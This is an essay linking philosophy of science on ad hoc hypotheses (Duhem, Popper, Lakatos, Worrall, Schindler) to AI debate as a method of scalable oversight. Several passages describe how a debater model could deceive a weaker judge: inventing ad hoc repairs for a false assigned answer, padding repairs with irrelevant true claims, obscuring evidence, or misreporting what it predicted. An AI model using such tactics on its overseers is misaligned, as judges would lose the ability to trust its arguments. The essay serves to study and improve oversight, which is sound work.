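# Telling principled defense from ad hoc rescue in AI-generated arguments

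## Core claims, auxiliary assumptions and AI debate

A language model arguing for a conclusion can answer most objections by changing something other than the conclusion. It may add an assumption, narrow a definition or dispute the evidence. People do this too, and they are often right to, since a true claim can conflict with a misleading measurement or rest on a badly chosen supporting assumption. But the same moves can also protect a false claim from objections indefinitely. Philosophers of science have worked for more than a century on how to tell the legitimate uses from the illegitimate ones, mostly using theories in physics as examples. The problem now has practical importance in AI research because, under some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, people or weaker models would decide what is true by listening to stronger models argue.

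The *core claim* is the conclusion that an arguer defends and will not give up. An *auxiliary assumption* is a further assumption that the core claim needs to imply anything checkable. A *repair* is any change the arguer makes to the auxiliary assumptions in reply to an objection, whether or not the change is justified. A *principled defense* is a repair supported by something other than the need to answer the objection. An *ad hoc rescue* is a repair whose only merit is that it removes the objection. Other writers use "ad hoc" more loosely. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) applies it even to the successful prediction of the planet Neptune, because astronomers devised that hypothesis to explain an anomaly.

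### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an excerpt from his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, argued that an experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis in physics. It can only condemn a group of them. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets out the logic in two schemas. Some hypotheses do face observation alone. Kepler's first law has each planet moving in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off any such ellipse would refute it:

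If h, then O. Not O. Therefore not h.

Newton's theory is different. Call his three laws of motion and his law of gravity T. From T alone nothing follows about where a planet will be on a given night. An astronomer has to add a set of auxiliary assumptions A, for example that only gravity acts on the planets and that the planets pull on one another much less than the Sun pulls on them. The schema then becomes:

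If T and A, then O. Not O. Therefore not (T and A).

Logically, a failed prediction shows only that the core claim, T, or some part of the auxiliary assumptions, A, is false. A defender can keep T by denying part of A. A more ambitious defender will also look for a replacement, A′, that together with T implies what observers saw.

One of Duhem's examples shows how easily a physicist can keep a core claim by changing an auxiliary assumption. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in a ray of polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He tried it and found no bands. But Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the intensity of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist who takes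 intensity to measure average potential energy instead can accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's proposition. Duhem compared a physicist trying to repair a theory to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and test each wheel.

Duhem confined the problem to physics. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none there, can give up the belief, or can decide that this is some other street, that brick looks different from what they thought, or that they are hallucinating. Quine thought all these revisions were available, though not equally sensible. His version is more relevant to language models because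 they argue about any subject.

Duhem also thought that some repairs are better than others. He imagined two physicists who face the same failed prediction, one of whom patches the details while the other replaces a fundamental assumption. Neither is making a logical error, he thought, and physicists eventually choose between the two approaches by "good sense". His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who defended the theory that light consists of particles by repeatedly correcting it and adding hypotheses. Biot stopped after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although he could have continued without contradicting himself. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that people don't all reach it at the same time. He thought that passions and interests cloud it most, and that vanity makes a physicist too indulgent toward his own system.

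### Le Verrier's two planets

By the 1840s Uranus was well off the path calculated from Newton's theory and the known planets. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews the explanations that astronomers proposed. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the older observations, but newer ones soon departed from his tables too. Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that some medium was slowing it, or that it had a massive moon. None of these fitted the data. The two remaining possibilities were that gravity works differently at great distances from the Sun, which would have meant giving up the core claim, and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

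Trusting Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier worked backward from the errors in Uranus's predicted position to the orbit of a planet that would cause them. In a paper of August 31, 1846, he gave the planet's longitude as 325°58′. On September 23, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched the area from the Berlin Observatory and found an object that was not on their star chart. By the next night it had moved, as a planet would. Neptune's true longitude on September 23 was 326°57′, about one degree from Le Verrier's prediction.

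Even this repair was partly wrong. Le Verrier had started from the distance given for the next planet by the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical rule of thumb that Neptune does not obey. He predicted an orbit of 217 years, but Neptune takes about 165 years to go around the Sun. The predicted and actual orbits happened to run close together around the time of the search. Benjamin Peirce of Harvard called the discovery a "happy accident", but after calculating Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, he changed his mind about its influence and agreed that it could account for the errors in Uranus's predicted path.

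*A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) recounts the history of a similar puzzle about Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the other planets explained 527 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), 38 fewer than observed. Simon Newcomb later corrected the difference to 43. Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed extra mass inside Mercury's orbit. At first he preferred a ring of small bodies, because a single planet of the required size should have been too bright to miss. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say he had watched a small spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him in person, was convinced, calculated an orbit for the planet and named it Vulcan.

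Astronomers looked for Vulcan at one eclipse after another. In 1878 two American observers reported sightings, but the positions they gave were incompatible. In 1908 an expedition to Flint Island in the Pacific photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, all of them already known. Other proposals also failed. Asaph Hall tried changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, but this gave the wrong motion for the Moon. Hugo von Seeliger proposed that fine particles were concentrated around the Sun, which satisfied Newcomb for a time. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from his general theory of relativity, without any extra matter. Vulcan does not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong.

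In both cases Le Verrier kept the same theory, revised the same auxiliary assumption (the list of bodies in the solar system) and told observers where to look. So a repair cannot be faulted merely for being a repair, or for being prompted by an anomaly. Gillies observes that the two problems had looked very alike, yet astronomers solved one by altering an auxiliary assumption and physicists solved the other by altering the main theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the two cases as a reason to expect little help from Duhem's good sense. Later philosophers wanted a firmer criterion, and Imre Lakatos judged a series of repairs by whether it yields new predictions that come true.

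The repair in the Neptune case was excellent, but the theory it saved turned out to be false. A good repair removes an objection and may add some support, but it does not establish the core claim.

### Popper's four stratagems

Karl Popper gives the best-known list of ways to save a theory from refutation in the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He called them "conventionalist stratagems", after the view that the laws of physics are human conventions which no observation can overturn. Popper thought this view could not be refuted by logic, so he proposed that scientists resolve not to save a theory by such means, and he offered a counter-rule for each.

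Suppose a model defends the claim that a city's new bus lanes have cut commuting times, and an objector cites a survey in which the average trip grew two minutes longer. The model could reply in several ways.

| Stratagem | How a model might use it | Popper's counter-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add a hypothesis | "Unrecorded roadworks slowed the traffic during the survey weeks." | Accept the addition only if it makes the whole system more testable. |
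| Change a definition | "Commuting time means time spent moving, so waiting at stops does not count." | Treat the result as a new system and examine it afresh. |
| Doubt the observer | "The survey team probably timed the trips carelessly." | Accept a repeatable result, or reject it in the light of counter-experiments. |
| Doubt the theorist | "A better analyst would find a way to square these figures with the claim." | Disregard appeals to derivations that nobody has yet produced. |

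Any of these replies could be correct. There may have been roadworks, and survey teams do make mistakes. Both of Le Verrier's planets are examples of the first kind of reply, and Bouvard's complaint about the old observations is an example of the third. Duhem discusses an example of the second. If a falling body does not accelerate evenly, a physicist will say that it was not in "free fall" and look for air resistance, which Duhem agreed is usually sensible. Popper himself allowed, as a harmless exception, the assumption that a single unrepeatable measurement was an error.

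He also conceded that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether its defenders are relying on stratagems. One has to see how they treat the theory when it is challenged. The final version of a model's argument is therefore not enough to judge it by. The final case for the bus lanes might define commuting time as time in motion from its first line, and a reader would have no reason to object. To see that the definition had changed, the reader would need a record of what the model said before the survey came up.

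In *Cosmology and convention*, Merritt (2017) applies Popper's list to present-day cosmology, which required making the list more precise. He counts an added hypothesis as a stratagem insofar as it has no potential falsifiers of its own. He also points out that a scientist can use the third stratagem silently, by omitting an awkward result. A model can do the same with an objection. By these tests, he argues, dark matter and dark energy entered cosmology as conventionalist stratagems. Yet he states that he is not criticizing the content of the cosmological model. This distinction is sound, because a hypothesis can enter a theory in a suspect way and still be true.

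### Debate as a method of oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer, human or machine, can supervise a stronger AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two models argue in front of a judge. Both models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. The proposal rests on one central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

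Irving and colleagues' clearest illustration of why it might hold comes from arithmetic. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many are below half that number. The judge cannot count them. But if the total is false, the count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then has to split that half, and the process repeats until the two disagree about a single number that the judge can test. For numbers of n bits this takes about n rounds, although the range holds 2ⁿ numbers. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, roughly the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one debater's answer without an opponent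 can settle only questions in the class NP, which most theorists believe is smaller.

The liar in the primes game cannot save a false claim by changing an auxiliary assumption, because every subclaim is a matter of fixed arithmetic. The agents in the first experiment in "AI safety via debate" were similarly constrained, since they could choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show but could not fake one. Two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed, and with six pixels the contest raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

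Ordinary questions leave more room for repair. In another of their examples, two debaters argue over where to go on vacation, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. That reply is a repair of Popper's first kind, and a good one if the service exists. If the first debater had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, it would have lost, because a debater that switches arguments admits defeat.

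The original game already punished giving up a position, even though the debaters chose their own answers. Many later versions assign the sides. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes debate as training systems to argue opposing sides of a question, with the winner rewarded. When only one of two answers is right, one debater has to defend a false answer in every round. If its opponent raises a sound objection, it gets no reward for conceding, so its only chance of winning is to repair its argument. Biot was free to stop defending the particle theory, but a debater assigned the wrong side is not. Because this incentive is built into the game, training will favor whatever repairs judges tend to accept, even if the model has no ill will.

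The debater with the right answer has the same incentive, though, so it will also make repairs, and some of them may be poor. Counting repairs is therefore a weak way to tell who is right.

Having an opponent does seem to help the judge. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) accordingly treats debate as a way to draw out adversarial information that a weak judge would not find alone. The benefit may depend on the judge. *Humans Correct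 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped human judges, but its effect on weaker models ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy.

The philosophers' criteria for a legitimate repair can help such judges only if repairs made for false core claims fail the criteria more often than repairs made for true ones. Neptune shows that there can be individual exceptions. A judge who knows less than the debaters must also be able to apply the criteria. Astronomers had telescopes, cameras and a definite region of sky to search, and still took from 1859 to 1908 to rule out Vulcan, while a debate judge has only the transcript and whatever time the rules allow. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, raise a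 separate difficulty because they may need no repair.

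## Independent tests and novel predictions

Suppose the model's defense of the city's bus lanes attributes the survey result to unrecorded roadworks. If this explanation is right, a contractor billed someone for the work, buses on the same streets ran late during those weeks, and trips in other districts took no longer than before. An opponent can check all of this without going back to the survey. Popper thought a legitimate repair must have further consequences like these. Later philosophers added that some of the consequences must turn out to be true, and that the arguer must not have used them to make the repair.

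### From single repairs to series

Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and could not be tested independently of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* reviews his two reasons for distrusting such hypotheses. First, he thought it circular to explain a fact by a hypothesis and then cite the same fact as the only reason to believe the hypothesis. He was probably wrong, because explaining a fact is different from giving evidence that it occurred. His second reason was better. He held that science should look for theories that rule out more and more, and a hypothesis with no further consequences rules out nothing new.

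Popper concluded that a legitimate repair increases the content of the whole theory. Adolf Grünbaum showed that Popper's definitions of content fail even for the repair that added Neptune, as Worrall explains in *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (2003). Astronomers had assumed that there were seven planets, which implied that nobody would ever see an eighth. The repaired theory contradicts that prediction, so it cannot include all of the old theory's content and add to it. Worrall proposes counting only correct predictions and excluding any data that the arguer used to make the repair.

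His example of Immanuel Velikovsky shows why the data have to be left out. Velikovsky argued that a comet from Jupiter had passed close to the Earth in biblical times, parting the Red Sea and bringing down the walls of Jericho. Other cultures that kept records at the time should have mentioned such catastrophes, but some did not. Velikovsky replied that these peoples had collectively forgotten the trauma. His revised theory correctly implies that their records don't mention the catastrophes, but he had used those same gaps to decide which cultures had forgotten.

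Lakatos argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that every theory conflicts with some evidence from the start, so a conflict alone cannot be a reason to drop one. He instead judged the whole series of theories that repairs produce. He called a series theoretically progressive if each theory has more empirical content than the one before, meaning that it forbids more observable states of affairs. The series is empirically progressive if each theory also leads to new facts. A series that is not progressive is degenerating.

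The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that Lakatos judged novelty partly by comparison. A prediction earned credit only if people would not have expected it from earlier theories in the series, any rival theory, or conventional wisdom. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose adherents predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society, then explained afterward why it had taken place in Russia.

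Lakatos also distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", which are summarized in Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*. A repair is ad hoc in the first sense if it makes no new predictions, in the second if none of its new predictions has come true, and in the third if it does not belong to the research programme's plan for developing the theory. Vulcan was never ad hoc in the first sense, since Le Verrier told observers where to look, but it was always ad hoc in the second. The second sense covers both untested and failed predictions. A judge should distinguish them, because an untested prediction is a reason to run the test, while a failed one counts against the repair.

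Lakatos set no deadline for success and accepted that a degenerating series can recover. One of his own examples shows why a deadline would be risky. The chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Jean Stas later measured chlorine's as 35.5. A defender of Prout could reply that the purification methods of the day had not produced a pure element. This was close to the truth, since natural chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of different weight that ordinary chemical methods do not separate. But no chemist of Stas's time could have confirmed the reply, so a judge who demanded a successful new prediction would have ruled against the better side.

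### Evidence the arguer did not use

Popper, and at first Lakatos, called a prediction novel if nobody knew it was true when the theory was framed. This criterion, known as temporal novelty, oddly makes the weight of evidence depend on dates. Astronomers had known about the anomalous motion of Mercury's perihelion for more than half a century when Einstein derived it, and most people still count the derivation as a great success for his theory. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was designed to solve. His discussion of Mercury suggested a slightly different criterion, now called use-novelty, which counts a fact as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory.

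Both proposals depend on the theorist's biography. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis (2016) imagines two scientists who independently arrive at the same hypothesis, though only one of them was trying to explain a certain fact. On Zahar's account, the hypothesis is then both ad hoc and not ad hoc. Votsis also cites historical work arguing that Einstein did have Mercury's perihelion in mind. If so, the standard example of use-novelty is wrong, even though historians know far more about how Einstein worked than a judge will usually know about an arguer.

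John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, developed use-novelty further. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, finds two incompatible versions of it in Worrall's work. The first depends on whether the theorist actually used the evidence. The second depends on whether the theory contains an adjustable parameter, regardless of how anyone arrived at the theory. An adjustable parameter is a quantity that the core claim leaves open and that someone can set to fit the evidence.

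The wave theory of light illustrates the second version. The core claim that light is a wave does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can pass the light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The theory now fits the bands, but they do not support the claim that light is a wave, because the physicist chose the wavelength to match them. With the wavelength fixed, the theory predicts the pattern that a single slit will produce. If that prediction succeeds, it supports the wavelength and the wave theory together.

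Worrall applies the same reasoning to the planets. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but it sometimes stops and moves backward for a while. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center, explained this by having Mars move on a small circle, an epicycle, carried around a larger one. They chose the epicycle's size and speed to produce the backward motion. In Copernicus's theory, Mars only appears to move backward because the Earth is overtaking it. Both theories correctly imply that Mars is nearest, and so brightest, in the middle of its backward motion. Worrall concludes that the brightness supports both theories, but the backward motion supports only Copernicus's. The epicycle is a standard example of ad hoc rescue, yet it passed an independent test while protecting the false claim that the Earth is at the center. A judge would have needed to compare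 the two theories to see which was better supported.

Evidence used to build a hypothesis can sometimes support it too. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws *k* tickets, putting each one back, gets *r* black ones, and proposes that the true proportion is close to *r*/*k*. The draws are excellent evidence for this hypothesis, although it was built from them. But nobody in this example doubts that the urn has a fixed proportion of black tickets. Worrall holds that evidence used in this way supports the specific version of a theory, provided there are independent grounds for the theory's core.

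In a debate the core claim is in dispute, so the condition is not met. If the judge already knew that the bus lanes had cut commuting times, the survey would be good evidence that something else had slowed the traffic. A judge who does not know whether they did cannot count the survey in the model's favor just because the roadworks explain it.

### Why prediction should matter

A theory can predict evidence, or a theorist can design it to fit the evidence, which is called accommodation. It is not obvious that the order should matter, since whether a fact fits a theory does not depend on when anyone learned it. John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not be so affected. Most philosophers who favor prediction now defend the modest position that a successful prediction is a symptom of some other good feature of the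 theory. Dellsén (2025) calls this position weak predictivism in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*.

In Patrick Maher's example, a coin is tossed 100 times. One person watches the first 99 tosses, which form an irregular sequence, and then predicts that the last will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so this person very probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The second person's advantage then mostly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern. The history of a claim therefore matters most to someone who cannot assess the claim directly, and a judge listening to stronger models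 is often in that position.

Peter Lipton's explanation is that a scientist who already knows the result a theory has to deliver has a motive to force the fit. Such a scientist, he wrote, "does whatever it takes to get it", adjusting the theory and its auxiliary assumptions even if the explanation gets worse. Someone making a prediction doesn't know the right answer, so has nothing to force the theory toward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the theory that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When chemists established that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Lipton argues that it helps to know that a theorist had the opportunity to force a theory, because scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is forced, especially in their own work.

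Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a statistical version of the worry. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every data point follows the errors as well as the underlying pattern, and it will predict new points badly. This is overfitting. Statisticians can guard against it with a score due to Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

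The score's first term rewards a close fit, and its second penalizes the flexibility that makes a close fit easy. In an example of Hitchcock and Sober's, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of the data. If a judge can see both theories and calculate their scores, Penny's successful prediction gives no further reason to prefer her theory. If the judge can't, her success is evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodating data, as Annie does, is a defective method only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting.

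Lipton's argument seems to apply even more strongly to a model assigned a conclusion than to a scientist, who can at least give up the theory. But both debaters have the same motive, so comparing how much each side has to force its argument might help the judge. The side with the true answer can often answer an objection with a real fact, while the other side more often has to invent one. The size of this difference in practice would have to be measured, since it doesn't follow from Lipton's argument.

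The comparison with overfitting is looser, because an argument in words has no agreed number of adjustable parameters. Still, each exception or special circumstance works much like a parameter, and an argument that adds one for every objection resembles a curve that bends to meet every point. Some objections will rest on mistakes. If one of several traffic surveys is faulty, a true account of the traffic should disagree with it, so an argument adjusted to agree with all of them probably contains an error.

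However, a close fit does not prove a fault. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses benign overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits noisy training data exactly and still performs well on new cases. The safest check is the one Penny passed: success on evidence that played no part in the construction.

### Contraction, fossils and Zeus

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium, the ether. The Earth's motion through it should have made the measured speed of light depend on direction, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such effect. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that bodies moving through the ether contract in the direction of motion, by just enough to explain the result. Their proposal is Popper's only example, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, of a hypothesis that is ad hoc because nobody can test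 it independently.

The contraction hypothesis was a poor example because it has a testable consequence of its own, as Grünbaum pointed out in 1959. The hypothesis removes the effect of the apparatus's orientation, but the apparatus's velocity should still make a difference. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this difference in 1932 and did not find it. Popper conceded the point, as Schindler recounts, but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity and so more ad hoc. Grünbaum later concluded instead that an ad hoc hypothesis can have independent consequences as long as these are unsupported or false at the time.

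Schindler thinks neither answer captures what physicists objected to. Einstein called the contraction hypothesis ad hoc, and Lorentz himself admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial, but the historian Gerald Holton found that nobody had any real interest in the hypothesis's independent predictions. This is a good reason to doubt that scientists mean "untestable" or "unsupported" by "ad hoc", but a weaker objection to using independent tests to catch bad repairs. The hypothesis had a further consequence, and it failed when two physicists checked that consequence. The more serious practical problem is that they checked it 45 years after the original anomaly.

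The "Gosse dodge", named after the Victorian naturalist Philip Gosse, has the opposite problem because it passes too easily. A creationist who is shown fossils that seem to refute the biblical account of creation replies that God put them in the rocks. Worrall regarded this as ad hoc because nothing else supports it. The philosopher Eric Barnes answered that the creationist can state the hypothesis so that it covers all fossils, including those still in the ground. It then correctly predicts that people will find more fossils.

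Schindler mentions two replies. One is that the hypothesis may be too vague for anything to refute, in which case it is not a serious candidate. The other is that independent evidence must differ in kind from the evidence that prompted the repair, and more fossils do not. He sympathizes with both replies but still thinks a hypothesis can have independent support and be ad hoc. A further reply uses Lakatos's comparative notion of novelty. Everyone expects more fossils, whatever they believe about the first ones, so finding them does not favor one view over another. A geologist who predicts which species will turn up in which layer of rock takes a risk that the creationist avoids.

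Votsis's example is simpler and, for debates between models, more worrying. It starts with the hypothesis that Zeus exists, is sometimes angry, and lights up the sky with thunderbolts whenever he is. Someone who introduced this hypothesis only to explain lightning has no independent test for it. The example then adds the claim that objects near the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 meters per second squared. The combined hypothesis has plenty of extra testable content, all of it confirmed, but it explains lightning no better. A language model can easily pad a repair with relevant-sounding true statements in the same way, and a judge who checks a few of them will find them true.

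Votsis replies by looking at how the parts of a hypothesis are connected. Roughly, two parts are disjointed if they share no true consequences, neither makes the other more or less probable, and everything they imply together already follows from one of them alone. A claim about Zeus and a claim about falling bodies are disjointed, whereas Newton's laws and the existence of Neptune are not. Votsis wanted a measure that a machine could compute, with automated science in mind, but he concedes that his measure is impractical as it stands.

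A judge can also use a cruder check by removing the repair and seeing whether the prediction still follows from what remains. Bodies would fall at the same rate without Zeus, so their falling is no evidence for Zeus. The roadworks explanation passes the check, because without it there is no reason to expect late buses on those particular streets.

### What scientists say

These philosophers disagree partly because they have different intuitions about what scientists value. Historical cases have not settled the matter. Worrall argued, for instance, that Augustin-Jean Fresnel's contemporaries gave his wave theory more credit for explaining patterns they already knew than for correctly predicting a bright spot in the middle of a disk's shadow. Schindler instead ran an online survey, reported in "Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness". He received complete answers from 492 scientists (214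 natural and 278 social) and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one. He recruited them through mailing lists, social media and heads of department.

One question was whether predicting new phenomena correctly or explaining known ones is better evidence for a theory. Another was about the use of ad hoc hypotheses. For the third, Schindler described ad hoc hypotheses as ones introduced to save a theory from refutation, and asked participants how strongly they agreed, on a five-point scale, that each of four other features identifies them. The last four rows of the table give the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

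| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Known phenomena explained are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Scientists should never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| They may use them in certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
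| Ad hoc hypotheses are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |
| Ad hoc hypotheses lack independent empirical support | 60.3% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| They have many free parameters | 54.2% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| They are not testable | 50.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| They do not cohere well with what we know | 43.5% | 40.0% | 39.5% |

Natural scientists and philosophers narrowly prefer prediction, but social scientists do not. Schindler suggests that social scientists may undervalue prediction, which might have contributed to their field's trouble replicating published results. Alternatively, he suggests, they may be reacting sensibly to a subject in which many causes interact and reliable predictions are rare. If the second explanation is right, a judge who insists on successful predictions will be too strict in debates about history or policy, including debates about bus lanes.

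The three groups are closer on ad hoc hypotheses. Most participants tolerate them under certain conditions. The conditions they wrote in most often included that the hypothesis is testable, has no alternative, is temporary, and is openly labeled as ad hoc by its author. Popper's original criterion, untestability, drew the most disagreement of the four features. People who thought scientists should never use ad hoc hypotheses were also more likely to regard them as untestable, so part of the dispute may be about what "ad hoc" means.

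The survey has limits. Another 226 people started it but didn't finish, and those who took part may be unusually interested in such questions. Schindler left out use-novelty because he doubted that participants would understand it. The answers are also opinions about evidence, and a majority could be wrong about whether prediction is a sign of truth.

### What the arguer had already seen

To apply Popper's criterion, a judge has to work out what a repair implies and find a way to check it. Use-novelty also requires the judge to know what evidence the arguer had seen when it framed the claim. This is hard to establish even when the arguer is a person. Schindler finds no sign that scientists say whether they used a given result in constructing a theory, or that they try to find out. Michael Gardner proposed a more practical rule, that a result counts as novel only if the theorist did not know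 it. A theorist who knew the result might have unconsciously tailored the theory to it.

Gardner's rule helps little with a language model trained on most published text. Nearly any result the model can cite may have been in its training data, so the judge can count almost nothing as novel, whether the core claim is true or false. The model's account of what it used is weak evidence. Dellsén notes that people evaluating a theory may receive mistaken or deliberately deceptive information about what its author predicted. *State of the field* describes an imaginary scientist who passes off data she already has as a successful prediction, and quotes Gardner's view that this would resemble fabricating results.

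Dellsén also identifies an advantage of accommodation that carries over to debate. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to fabricate data that confirm it, whereas someone who fits a theory to existing data had no such motive when the data were collected. In a debate, a model that explains its opponent's survey did not invent the survey. When a model announces a prediction and then reports the confirmation itself, the judge should ask for the source.

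A judge can sometimes obtain a truly novel prediction by asking the model about evidence it has not seen. This could be an event after the model's training ended, a new measurement, or a document that only the judge holds, as long as the model commits to an answer before seeing the result. In the bus-lane debate, the judge could ask the model to name the streets where buses ran late during the survey weeks, then check its answer against the arrival times. The judge can also put the model's assumptions on record by questioning it before the objection comes up, although a capable model may have anticipated the objection.

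Worrall's version in terms of adjustable parameters can be applied without knowing the history of an argument, and it is easier to apply to a model than to a person. Nobody could make Le Verrier forget the observations of Uranus and start again with different ones. But a judge with access to the model can give a fresh copy the same core claim and an altered survey, in which the delays occur on other streets. If the copy moves the roadworks to those streets, their location was a parameter set to fit the survey. A model that relied on real evidence of roadworks would have to leave them where they were.

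## Whether a repair follows from what is already accepted

A judge may have to decide before anyone can run an independent test. The contractor's invoices for the roadworks might be unavailable, for example. But the judge may know that the city resurfaces its main roads every July and that the survey took place in July, which is a reason to expect roadworks whatever the survey found. Some philosophers think a repair is principled if the theory it protects or accepted background knowledge gives a reason to believe it, and ad hoc if neither does.

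### Schindler's definition

Schindler calls this the coherentist conception of ad hocness. Suppose someone introduces a hypothesis H to save a theory T from refutation by data E, and let B be the accepted background theories. H is ad hoc if and only if:

1. E is evidence for H, and
2. neither T nor B provides a good reason to believe H rather than its denial.

The first condition is trivially met because people choose repairs to fit the data, so the judgment depends on the second. T or B might give a reason for H by entailing it, explaining why it is true, or ruling out the alternatives. If H gives a quantity a particular value, the reason has to favor that value over others. Schindler also requires the theory that supplies the reason to have evidence of its own, because otherwise an arguer could invent a theory to justify any repair.

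Schindler's main example is Ptolemy's treatment of Mercury and Venus. Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition got this result by requiring the center of each planet's epicycle to stay on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in their theory, or in the physics of the time, gave a reason for this rule. Copernicus's system doesn't need it. The orbits of Mercury and Venus lie inside the Earth's, so neither planet can ever appear far from the Sun. Schindler counts Ptolemy's rule as ad hoc even though it correctly predicted that Venus would never appear far from the Sun. Copernicus complained that the parts of the old system did not belong together, as if an artist had copied the head, hands and feet from different models and produced "a monster rather than a man". He did not object to epicycles as such,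 and used many himself.

Copernicus's theory implied that the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as the Earth moves around the Sun, but astronomers could not detect any shift until the nineteenth century. He explained this by saying that the stars are much farther away than people thought. He was right, but Schindler counts this repair as ad hoc because it conflicted with the background theories of the time.

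His definition probably does not support this verdict. Copernicus's theory did provide a reason to believe in distant stars, since if the Earth moves and no shift is visible, the stars must be very far away. Schindler uses the same reasoning to show that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newton's theory, given the errors in Uranus's predicted path, was a good reason to believe in another planet. He also states his view more loosely, saying that a hypothesis is ad hoc if it fails to cohere with the theory *or* with the background. The distant stars are ad hoc under that version, but so are many true claims that overturn accepted beliefs. The formal version allows an arguer to justify a repair by appealing to the core claim, even though that claim is what a debate is about.

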